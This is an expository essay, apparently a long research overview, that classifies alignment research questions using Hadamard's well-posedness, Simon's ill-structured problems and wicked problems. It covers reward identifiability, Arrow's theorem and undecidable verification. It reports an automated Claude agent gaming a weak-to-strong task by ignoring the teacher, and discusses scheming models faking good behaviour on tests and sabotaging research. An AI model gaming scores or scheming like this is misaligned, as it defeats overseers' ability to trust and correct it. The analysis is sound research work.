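# Well-posed, ill-structured and wicked problems as ways of classifying alignment research questions

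## Alignment questions and three ways of classifying problems

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and to show that they do. A computer can score answers to some of its open questions in minutes, while other questions have divided moral philosophers for centuries. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have started to hand parts of this research to the systems themselves, so knowing which questions suit a machine now matters in practice. People in other fields were classifying problems long before alignment research existed. A mathematician began to separate well-posed problems from ill-posed ones in 1902. In 1973 a pioneer of artificial intelligence examined the difference between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and in the same year two professors of design and city planning called the problems of social policy "wicked".

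### What alignment researchers work on

In this field, a model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, usually the connection strengths in a neural network. Training is the process of setting those numbers. Developers run the model on examples, compare its output with what they wanted, and use an algorithm to adjust the numbers slightly to improve the output. The right answers attached to these examples are called labels. Where there is no single right answer, developers often use a reward function, a rule that scores each action or outcome, and train the model to maximize its total score.

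Developers choose the training examples and the score rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, and they find out afterwards what behaviour results. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the property they care about, so a model can score well without having that property. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which one of the company's Claude models was assigned to find better ways for a strong model to learn from a weak teacher on a set of mathematics problems. Claude noticed that, for most of the problems, whichever answer came up most often was right. It therefore ignored the teacher and had the strong model give that answer every time. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry because its score did not measure learning from a teacher.

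A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, which lets researchers compare models or training methods. Public benchmarks exist for many kinds of misbehaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) mentions one for deception and one for compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its safety rules. These benchmarks are proxies too. A model that does well on a deception benchmark has been honest on that benchmark, but its score doesn't show how honest it is elsewhere.

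The question is pressing when the worry is scheming. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This definition is wider than that of other writers, who reserve the word for a model that behaves well in training to gain power later. It still excludes isolated cheating, as in the mathematics example, where a model games a score without a hidden plan. A scheming model would have a reason to behave well on every test it recognised as a test, so good test results are weak evidence against scheming.

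### Why laboratories want to hand questions over

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps by itself, such as proposing methods, running experiments and writing up results. In the weak-teacher experiment, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues started nine copies of Claude, each in its own sealed-off computing environment. The agents thought up ideas, trained models to test them, analysed the results, and shared findings and code through a forum and a common store. Nobody told them in which order to work; in earlier trials, a prescribed workflow had made them do worse. Each agent cost about $22 an hour.

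One argument for giving well-specified problems to AI agents is that it frees scarce human researchers for other work. Wen and colleagues say that they have far more promising research directions than researchers, and that every hour someone spends on a well-specified problem is unavailable for "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". Agents are also easy to multiply, so thousands working in parallel could in principle do months of human research in hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) adds that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and that safety research done at human speed may fall behind.

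OpenAI has similar plans for AI research in general. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026) quotes the company's description of a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

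These plans use "well-defined" and "well-specified" to separate the work that goes to agents from the work that stays with people. But these are everyday words, and a question can be vague in more than one way. It may have no agreed test for an answer, or it may have a good test that several incompatible answers pass. Its meaning may also depend on who is asking.

Misjudging which questions to hand to agents causes problems in both directions. If people keep questions that agents could answer, they waste the scarce hours that the agents were meant to free. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry much more about people handing over questions they should have kept. They consider a plan in which today's agents help gather evidence that the next generation of agents is not scheming. Each generation then does the same for its successor and takes on a larger share of the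 work, until people hand over the main responsibility for the research. The plan could fail because an agent sabotages the work, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model, though people would at least know about that second failure. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a third possibility, in which honest agents produce research that looks convincing but is wrong.

In most fields later work would catch such errors. Researchers trying to make models more capable can repeatedly change the training and test the model on a benchmark, so a bad idea soon leads to a low score. In alignment, the true signal would be a deployed model doing something harmful, which would come only after the mistake had been made. This is more an argument about future agents than a finding about present ones, and Bowkis and colleagues note that many of the errors current models make in research are fairly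 easy to spot. But the argument explains why Chen and colleagues chose to begin with failures that already have benchmarks. An objective test can show whether a fix for these failures has worked, so flawed human judgement is less likely to let an error through.

### Five questions

Discussing alignment research in general hides how much its questions differ, so it helps to consider a few specific ones. Each question below counts as alignment research because an answer would help make AI systems act as intended, or help show that they do.

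(A) How can one train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels? The weak model stands in for human beings, and the strong one for a future system that knows more than the people who supervise it. A typical task is to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. The weak model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the strong model has to learn from these labels without picking up the mistakes. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

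(trained strong model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The "best possible" score is the one the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test right and the strong model could reach 80%. A training method that brings the strong model to 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap, or 0.75. Anthropic picked this problem for its agents because it has one objective measure of success, and warned that most alignment problems are much less neat.

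(B) Which reward function explains an agent's observed behaviour? Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers the reward function. More than one reward function may fit the same behaviour. For example, a driver who takes the longer road home every evening may like the view, or she may hate the traffic lights on the shorter one. A machine that could reliably infer the right explanation could learn what people want by watching what they do. The same methods, applied to an AI system, might reveal its goals.

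(C) Which algorithm does a trained network carry out? The developers can read every number in the network and record every intermediate value while it runs, but they lack a description of the procedure that a person could follow. A network that adds two-digit numbers correctly might carry the one, or it might have stored a table of answers. The two can give the same answers to the sums someone has thought to try, and may differ on the rest. If researchers could identify the procedure, they would depend less on behaviour, which a scheming model can fake.

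(D) How likely is it that the next model is scheming? Bowkis and colleagues call the answer an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate, given all the evidence, of the probability that the new system is not scheming. The evidence might include honesty tests, measurements of the network's internal state, and experiments on smaller models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Someone then has to judge how much evidence each result provides about the new model, and to what extent the results could be wrong for the same reasons. Ten studies that rest on the same mistaken assumption provide little more evidence than one. No one can check the estimate directly by putting the model where it could do serious harm and watching what it does.

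(E) Whose values should an AI system act on, and how should conflicts between them be settled? The definition of alignment at the start refers to what "people intend", but people intend different things. For example, an employee might ask an office assistant that her employer pays for and another company trained to help her draft a complaint against the employer. Somebody has to decide how much weight each party's wishes get, and the employee, the employer and the developer may each reject a decision made by the others. Experiments can show what a model does in such a case, and surveys can show what people think of it, but neither can settle what the model ought to do.

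### Three classifications made for other purposes

Almasy (2007), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, traces the idea of a well-posed problem to a 1902 paper by Jacques Hadamard on partial differential equations (the kind that describe heat, waves and electric fields) and their physical meaning. In the mature form of the idea, a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique and changes continuously with the data. Hadamard wanted to distinguish mathematical problems that could correspond to something in nature from those that could not. Park (2026), in *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory*, connects this aim with the positivism of Hadamard's circle, the view that science should keep to what can be observed. Hadamard thought an outcome would look like pure chance to us if it depended on differences too small for anyone to observe.

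In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University used "ill structured" as a residual label for problems without a definite structure. He asked whether AI programs faced some barrier to solving these problems that they did not face with well-structured ones. He concluded that there is no real boundary between the two groups, and that there was no reason to expect machines to need new and unknown kinds of problem solving for ill-structured problems.

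In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued against trying to put social policy on a scientific footing. They said that science had developed by working on "tame" problems, while policy problems are "wicked". In their view, nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively, and a society with many competing values has no undisputed public good against which to measure a policy.

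None of the three classifications was designed to sort research questions for machines. Hadamard's conditions concern a mathematical problem and its data, and do not mention a solver. Rittel and Webber were writing about human planners and the public. Simon came closest, but he argued that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, which makes it awkward to classify questions by it.

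A problem can also fit one of these labels without fitting the others. For example, the problem of finding two whole numbers that add up to ten is ill-posed in Hadamard's sense because it has several solutions. Yet a child can check any answer, and a simple program can list them all. Since a problem can fail one of Hadamard's conditions and still be solvable by a machine, one should not assume that ill-posed questions in alignment research are beyond what machines can solve.

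Two issues remain for the five questions above: which of them fail which conditions, and whether failing a condition predicts that an AI agent cannot do the work. The second has to be judged by what agents have managed and failed to do, with some caution about the failures, since later agents may succeed where current ones fail. Bowkis and colleagues and Anthropic instead sort research tasks mainly by how well anyone can check the result. If that predicts agents' successes and failures better than the classifications of Hadamard, Simon, or Rittel and Webber, the older categories will need some other use, perhaps in explaining why certain answers are so hard to check.

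## Hadamard's conditions and questions that may have no answer

To apply Hadamard's conditions, write x for a possible solution, y for the data, and A for the rule that turns each solution into the data it would produce. Solving the problem means working backwards: given y, find an x such that A(x) = y. In a hospital scanner, x is the inside of the patient's body, y is a set of X-ray readings, and A is the physics of how tissue absorbs X-rays. A set of lecture notes, *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025), gives the conditions for problems of this kind:

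- Existence: every y in the set of possible data has at least one solution x.
- Uniqueness: no y has more than one.
- Continuity: x changes continuously with y, so a small enough error in the data causes only a small error in the solution.

A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed.

According to Almasy, Hadamard's 1902 paper required only that a solution exist for arbitrary data and be unique, although the lecture notes credit all three requirements to it. In his 1911 Columbia University lectures, printed as *Four Lectures on Mathematics* (Hadamard, 1915), Hadamard still explained a "correctly set" problem by analogy with algebra, where such a problem has a finite number of solutions, and exactly one if the equations are linear. A few pages later, he dismissed any problem whose results are "utterly changed by an infinitesimal error in starting", because it could have no meaning in applications.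 So he was already using the third requirement, stability, but had not made it part of the definition. Almasy dates Hadamard's best-known example of instability to a 1923 publication, and credits another mathematician with first stating the three requirements together.

The example uses Laplace's equation, u_xx + u_yy = 0, which describes, among other things, the electric potential in a flat region that contains no charges. Suppose someone knows the potential u and its slope along the edge y = 0, and wants to find u further in. If both are zero along the edge, u is zero everywhere. Now add a small ripple to the slope:

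u(x,0) = 0 and u_y(x,0) = (1/n) sin(nx)

The solution is

u(x,y) = (1/n²) sin(nx) sinh(ny)

where sinh, the hyperbolic sine, grows exponentially. With n = 10 the ripple has height 0.1, and at y = 1 the solution reaches about 110. With n = 20 the ripple is only 0.05 high and the solution reaches about 606,000. Halving the error has made its effect more than 5,000 times worse. A solution exists for every n and there is only one, so the problem fails on continuity alone.

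Hadamard blamed the pairing of the equation with the data. Laplace's equation has exactly one solution if we specify the value of u all the way round the boundary of a region, but not its slope. If we change a sign in the equation so that it describes waves, starting values and starting slopes are the right data after all. He remarked that nobody could have guessed that a sign would matter so much, though it fits the physics, since the motion of a gas does follow from its initial positions and speeds. Whether Laplace's equation is well-posed therefore depends on which data go with it.

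### What someone has to fix first

For an alignment research question, too, someone has to settle what the data are, how they depend on the answer, and which solutions are admissible. The choice of admissible solutions matters because an equation such as x² = −1 has no real solutions but two complex ones. Continuity also requires a measure of distance for both the data and the solutions. Alignment researchers rarely put their questions in this form, so the check below is reasoning from the definition.

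Question D is how likely it is that the next model is scheming. The answer is a probability, so the admissible solutions are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the distance between two answers is their difference. The data are the problem, because there is no agreed list of what counts as evidence or rule for how often a scheming model would produce each result. Two assessors could read the same file and arrive at 2% and 30% without either making an arithmetic mistake.

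A narrower version of the question is well-posed. Suppose the only evidence is that the model passed one honesty test. If schemers pass the test 90% of the time, other models pass it 99% of the time, and one model in ten is a schemer, then the probability that this model is a schemer is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.891), or about 9%. But nobody knows how often schemers would actually pass or what proportion of models are schemers.

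Question E, whose values an AI system should act on, lacks more of what Hadamard's conditions presuppose. The data could be people's votes, their behaviour, or the judgements they would make after long reflection. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that asking whether a system is aligned requires saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. The solution could be a ranking of outcomes, a list of rules or a procedure for settling disputes, and there is no accepted measure of how far apart two moral codes are. In Hadamard's setting, the data y are given before anyone looks for the solution x, but here the data may change as the system acts. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for the way an AI system's actions can change the preferences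 by which people later judge it.

As usually stated, then, D and E are still unposed rather than ill-posed. Mathematicians have standard remedies for ill-posed problems, but an unposed problem first needs someone to choose how to specify it. Much of the disagreement about E is over those choices.

### Values that no single ranking can satisfy

One natural way to pose E is to take each party's ranking of the options as data and ask for a single ranking that combines them fairly. In the case of the employee who wants an office assistant's help with a complaint against her employer, the assistant could help her in confidence, refer her to an outside adviser, or help her and notify the employer. She ranks the options in that order. The employer prefers notification, then confidential help, then referral, since it would rather she drafted the complaint in the office than took it to a lawyer. The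 developer prefers referral, then notification, then confidential help. Two of the three parties prefer confidential help to referral, two prefer referral to notification, and two prefer notification to confidential help, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that the group's order of any two options depend only on how individuals order those two. As *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recounts, the only rules that satisfy these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. *AI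 Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to training from human feedback and concludes that no unique voting rule can treat everyone who gives feedback equally. The word "unique" understates the result, because under Arrow's conditions no such rule exists, so the problem fails Hadamard's requirement that a solution exist.

Relaxing a condition makes a solution possible again. A points system, in which each voter's first choice gets two points and the second gets one, always produces a group ranking (sometimes with ties), but a third option can affect the order of the other two. If all the options lie on one line, such as from more to less cautious, and everyone likes options less the further they are from their favourite, an odd number of voters can safely use majority voting. If people can report how strongly they feel on a common scale, one can add up the scores. These methods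 can disagree, so the problem that had no solution now has several. Hadamard noticed something similar in linear algebra. The equations x + y = 2 and 2x + 2y = 5 have no solution, but changing the 5 to a 4 gives them infinitely many.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets Arrow aside for roughly this reason: the assumption that one cannot compare different people's preferences may not bind an AI system. He thinks population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, poses a worse problem. The simplest theorem he presents comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and uses four principles, each of which sounds mild. With made-up numbers for welfare, they collide like this:

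1. Start with 1,000 people at welfare 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a million people at welfare 1, whose lives are just worth living. By the first principle this is no worse, since everyone who was there gains and the newcomers have lives worth living.
2. Now put all 1,001,000 people at welfare 2. The second principle, aversion to inequality, makes this at least as good, provided the added group was large enough.
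3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better, because everyone gains and all remain equal.
4. But by the fourth principle some population with very high welfare, here the original 1,000, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, including the one just reached.

The four principles therefore imply that the final population is both better and not better than the first, so no ranking of all possible populations satisfies all four.

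Learning values from people instead of writing them down doesn't avoid this problem. Eckersley points out that a learned ranking, if complete, must still break one of the principles somewhere, and that human supervisors' own choices between pairs of outcomes will contain the same conflict. Someone could give up a principle, and some philosophers do accept that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which takes up Eckersley's argument, quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves as saying that choosing a theory here means choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much.

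Eckersley would rather weaken the requirement for a complete ranking. In his first version, the system may treat two outcomes as incomparable. It must then treat at least two of the comparisons in the circle this way, because if only one were left open, the others would together imply the wrong ranking for it. In his second version, the system assigns probabilities to rankings. Any single ranking violates at least one of the n principles in the circle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one principle must have a probability of violation of 1/n or more. For the four principles above, that is 25%. Under either version a solution exists again, but some cases leave the system without a clear choice. Eckersley suggests, for example, that it could act only when one option is clearly more likely to be best and otherwise ask a person.

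The theorem may matter less for systems people actually build, because its proof needs populations as large as the second principle calls for. Software that allocates beds among 400 patients, for example, will never compare such populations. Eckersley replies that the same tensions already affect hospitals and bureaucracies. That is plausible, but a tension is weaker than a contradiction, and he doesn't show that decisions on that scale produce a circle. The result counts against posing E as a complete ranking of every possible world, but leaves more modest ways of posing it open.

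### Undecidable questions still have answers

A second group of impossibility results concerns checking a system rather than choosing its values. One example is the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). It assumes that the values are already settled and that a "judge" program returns true or false for any input and output. The question is whether a given AI system satisfies the judge on every possible input.

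No program can correctly classify every system as aligned or misaligned. Suppose a verifier could. Someone could then write a system that runs a copy of the verifier on the system's own code and does the opposite of the verdict, misbehaving if the verdict is "aligned" and behaving if it is "misaligned". The verifier would be wrong about that system. This is an instance of Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute.

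The proof assumes that the verifier must handle every possible program, including those designed to defeat it, with no limit on memory or running time. Melo and colleagues show what happens without that assumption. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of steps on an input of fixed length, say L bits, so a verifier can try all 2^L inputs. This makes the question decidable, but the check is hardly practical, since 300 bits give more possible inputs than there are atoms in the visible universe. It takes less computation to build the guarantee into the system, which then runs the judge on each output before releasing it and replaces any output the judge rejects with a default known to be acceptable. Agents can make the question undecidable again, because a program that keeps calling a network until some condition holds may never stop, but a step counter that forces the program to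 stop prevents this.

An undecidable question can still meet Hadamard's first condition, that a solution exists, in each particular case. For any given system and judge, the question has exactly one answer, yes or no, whether or not anyone can find it. Undecidability means that no single method finds the answer in every case. The search for such a method can be posed as a problem in its own right, and that problem has no solution, but a researcher who wants to know about one system isn't trying to solve it.

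Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, thinks the result of Melo and colleagues is too limited. He accepts that one can in principle check a single finite system, but says the check may be intractable, meaning that it takes more computing time than anyone will ever have. Certifying a property across all finite systems at once is undecidable, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system able to rewrite itself needs a guarantee that covers all finite systems, since no one knows which finite configuration it will turn into next.

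That last step is the weak one, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem depends on allowing finite structures of any size, whereas a system on known hardware can only reach configurations that fit on it. Developers could also permit only modifications that come with a proof that they preserve the property, much as Melo and colleagues would build systems out of verified parts. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach, known as proof-carrying code, and calls it a sacrifice because the system can no longer change arbitrarily. It is, but the sacrifice may be worthwhile. His point about intractability is stronger, since even a system with limited memory has far too many configurations to check one by one.

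### Großmann's argument that alignment is unsolvable

In November 2026, Großmann combined both kinds of result into a broader claim, arguing that alignment is not well defined and that wherever someone makes it concrete, it is not solvable. He also argues that solving it would not be enough to keep society safe. The first claim largely agrees with the finding that E is unposed. The second is about whether a solution exists, and he supports it with several arguments.

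Computational limits make verification difficult. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and the problem is undecidable for systems that can run arbitrary programs. Monitoring a system in use is also limited. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Sarah Ball and colleagues that some models admit harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. Training relies on proxies, and a system that optimises a proxy hard enough can do worse on the real goal. Useful and harmful abilities also overlap. For example, a model building a secure chat application, with orders not to attack any software, may notice an unknown flaw in a code library and reveal it by working around it. Rare failures add up with heavy use, so a system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times in a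 billion.

The claim that alignment is unsolvable wherever it is concrete is false if taken literally. Großmann's example of a concrete target is restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. A filter of the kind Melo and colleagues describe meets that target every time, with a few lines of code, as long as the agent cannot get round the filter. Großmann concedes that "narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions". He defends in detail the more limited claim that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use.

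The evidence for the limited claim is uneven. A worst-case result rules out a method that works quickly on every instance, but engineers solve individual instances of NP-complete problems every day. Großmann acknowledges this and answers that a general guarantee has to cover the worst case. That is fair, but it means the result matters only to those who want a general guarantee. The failures of current training methods show that those methods are inadequate, but not that no method could work. The arithmetic of rare failures bears on his other claim, about sufficiency, rather than on solvability. A system might meet a concrete target such as "fewer than one failure in a million uses", though that might not be good enough.

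Großmann's case is strongest for targets such as "causes no harm". A judge program can't determine from an output alone whether it will cause harm, because that depends on what happens in the world afterwards. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would add a model of the world and prove safety relative to that model, and he is right that the proof is only as good as the model. In practice, people replace the target they care about with one a program can check. The replacement may be solvable, but whether it is a fair substitute remains open.

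### Regularisation

Mathematicians faced a similar choice between abandoning a problem and changing it. Hadamard's verdict on ill-posed problems influenced them for decades. *Methodology of Syntheses of Knowledge* collects later comments on it, including a complaint that people had thought it unreasonable even to try to solve such problems, although they are common in geology, astronomy and engineering. Attitudes changed with regularisation, which adds an assumption or penalty that gives the problem one stable solution.

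The smallest example is the equation x₁ + x₂ = 2. It has infinitely many solutions, among them (1, 1), (0, 2) and (500, −498). Instead of solving it exactly, look for the pair that makes this sum as small as possible:

(x₁ + x₂ − 2)² + L(x₁² + x₂²)

The first term measures how badly a pair fits the data. The second is a penalty on large numbers, and L, a positive number, sets its weight. Setting the derivative with respect to each unknown to zero gives x₁ + x₂ − 2 + Lx₁ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 2 + Lx₂ = 0. Subtracting one from the other shows that x₁ = x₂, and so

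x₁ = x₂ = 2/(2 + L)

With L = 0.1, both numbers are about 0.95. They add up to 1.90 rather than 2, and this small misfit is the tradeoff for a unique answer. The answer is also stable, because an error in the 2 on the right-hand side changes each number by less than half of that error.

The preference for (1, 1) over (0, 2) came from the penalty, not the equation. Penalising x₂ four times as heavily as x₁, with L(x₁² + 4x₂²), moves the answer close to (1.6, 0.4) for small L, although the data are the same.

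Looking for the best fit can restore existence as well. No number equals both 2 and 3, but 2.5 minimises the sum of the squared errors. One can also narrow the set of admissible solutions. In Hadamard's example, someone who already knows that the potential stays below a fixed bound as far as y = 2 can rule out the huge ripples, and a small enough error at the edge then has little effect at y = 1. *Regularização, aprendizagem profunda e interdisciplinaridade em problemas inversos mal-postos* (2025), a Portuguese text on ill-posed problems, distinguishes Hadamard's sense of well-posedness from that of the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, which allows this kind of prior restriction.

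Computers routinely solve problems of this kind. Hospital scanners reconstruct a slice of the body from X-ray readings, and *Mathematical Problems in Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2010) treats radar imaging as an inverse problem of the same family. The software needs an assumption from outside the data, such as that neighbouring points in an image usually look alike. Engineers can test that assumption by scanning an object whose internal structure they already know.

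That test is harder to carry out for alignment questions. In the worked version of D, the starting guess that one model in ten is a schemer serves as the penalty, and no one has a collection of known schemers from which to estimate it. For E, Eckersley considers the obvious counterpart of regularisation, setting an exchange rate between total welfare, average welfare and the avoidance of suffering, then maximising the weighted sum. He objects that a rate that seems sensible for today's population can let one goal dominate the others once the population grows. A machine could maximise the sum, but it would need the exchange rate first, and people who disagree about E will disagree about the rate.

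## Questions with several answers or unstable ones

Questions B and C are better defined than D and E. B asks which reward function explains an agent's behaviour, and C asks which algorithm a trained network carries out. In both cases researchers have data and can say what would count as an answer, but they tend to find many answers. Training a model can also violate Hadamard's third condition, because a small error in a reward or a small batch of bad examples can produce a very different model.

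### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

To infer an agent's reward function, a researcher first describes the agent's surroundings as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action in state s leads to state s'. A reward function R assigns a number to each such step, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by g^t, where the discount g lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The simplest assumption is that the agent follows a policy with the highest expected total of these discounted rewards. The researcher observes the policy and tries to infer R from it.

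An R that is zero everywhere fits every agent, because all policies then earn the same total and any behavior is optimal. The researcher can rule this answer out by requiring the observed policy to beat the alternatives by some margin, as Ng and Russell proposed in 2000, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

That still leaves a large family of answers. Take any function P that gives each state a number, and replace R with R + gP(s') − P(s). For an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

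[gP(s₁) − P(s₀)] + g[gP(s₂) − P(s₁)] + g²[gP(s₃) − P(s₂)] + … = −P(s₀)

As long as P is bounded, everything cancels except the first term. The agent's actions don't affect P(s₀), so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policies stay the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) credits this result, known as potential shaping, to a 1999 paper by Ng and co-authors.

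Suppose the driver's longer road home runs past a lake, she gets a reward of 1 for turning onto it and nothing for any other step, and g is 0.9. Let P be 10 on the lake road and 0 everywhere else. The new reward for turning onto the lake road is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the new reward for leaving it to arrive home is −10. Someone reading this reward function would think that she loves the lake and hates arriving home. Yet the total for the trip is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, the same as before, and she takes the same route.

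Observing an agent for longer won't single out one reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem for a noisier agent, which usually but not always picks the better action. Behaviour reveals such an agent's reward for each state and action only up to shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. Reward inference is one area where researchers use Hadamard's vocabulary themselves. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it ill-posed because several rewards can make the same policy optimal.

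Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues suggest considering every reward that fits the data and checking whether they all give the same result in the intended use. Shaping passes this check if the goal is to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. Other ambiguities fail it as soon as the environment changes. Suppose a robot pushes a cart that rolls left or right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 10 for left and −8 for right. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour. If new wheels then make the cart always roll right, the push is worth 1 under the first reward and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on where a step ends, many kinds of data place no limit on what an action is worth once its transition probabilities change.

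### When the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. But people make systematic mistakes that nobody has fully described. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call whatever turns a reward function into a policy, however badly, a "planner". When the agent is a person, the researcher has to infer the planner and the reward together.

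A single choice is enough to show the problem. Someone offered tea or coffee takes tea, and at least three explanations fit:

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | picks the higher reward | tea |
| −1 | 0 | picks the lower reward | tea |
| 0 | 0 | picks tea whatever the rewards | tea |

Observing more choices can't separate the first two rows. Reversing the sign of every reward and replacing the maximiser with a minimiser leaves behaviour identical in every situation, including those nobody has observed. The difference matters a great deal for an assistant designed to help, because under the second row it should bring coffee.

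Armstrong and Mindermann find that the natural remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The second row needs only two more minus signs than the first. Explanations of the third kind are close to the shortest possible, since any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and "she does what she does" adds almost nothing to that. This argument assumes a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, citing evidence from psychology, that a sensible account of a real person is longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how much thinking about the last digits of her social security number raises the price she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for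 wine.

People still guess each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and how people go wrong, which they didn't learn from observation alone. The two call these normative assumptions. Even asking the tea drinker what she likes requires one, because her answer is also behaviour, and it is evidence of her preferences only if we assume that she usually tells the truth.

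The same difficulty affects attempts to infer an AI system's goals. A scheming system would behave like a well-meaning one on any test it recognised. To tell the two apart by behaviour alone, researchers have to assume something about the planner, such as that the system can't recognise tests.

### What narrows the set of rewards

When the planner is known, other kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues analyse comparisons, in which a person says which of two fragments of behaviour is better. A person who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. In a common model of such mistakes, someone who picks the first fragment 73% of the time reveals that it is worth about 1 unit more than the second, since e/(1 + e) is about 0.73. Someone who never errs picks the first every time, whether the gap is 1 unit or 100. With unlimited noisy comparisons of fragments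 of any length, the reward is ambiguous only for steps that can't happen. But this result requires people's errors to follow the assumed formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data rarely fit such assumptions.

Observing the agent in several environments also helps, because two rewards that predict the same behaviour in one environment may predict different behaviour in another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough (their transition matrices are linearly independent), a learned reward will transfer to a new environment even though the data don't fully determine the reward. This method also fails to rule out the minimiser in the tea example, which behaves like the maximiser in every environment.

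The alternative is to assume more about the reward, which is regularisation again. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* uses sparsity, a preference for rewards that are zero almost everywhere. In the driver's case this rules out the reward of 10 for reaching the lake road and −10 for leaving it, but two rewards with a single non-zero entry still fit. One gives her 1 for turning onto the lake road, and the other gives her about 1.11 for arriving home from it. Another option is to fix part of the reward by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that a suitable reference function, or anchor, leaves exactly one solution, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation in the same way. That solution is still only one of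 a family of rewards that fit, and the data can't show that it is the agent's actual reward.

Sometimes any one of the possible answers is enough. *IR³* (2026), which tries to detect language models that game their rewards, recovers a model's reward up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. This is enough to tell which of two responses to the same prompt has the higher reward, and by how much, but not to compare responses to different prompts. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads the players to behave in approximately the same way as the exact reward would, though even this weaker goal can't always be achieved.

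### One network, many explanations

A mechanistic explanation of a network consists of an algorithm and an account of where in the network each step happens. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation of a network can meet the standard criteria for a good explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

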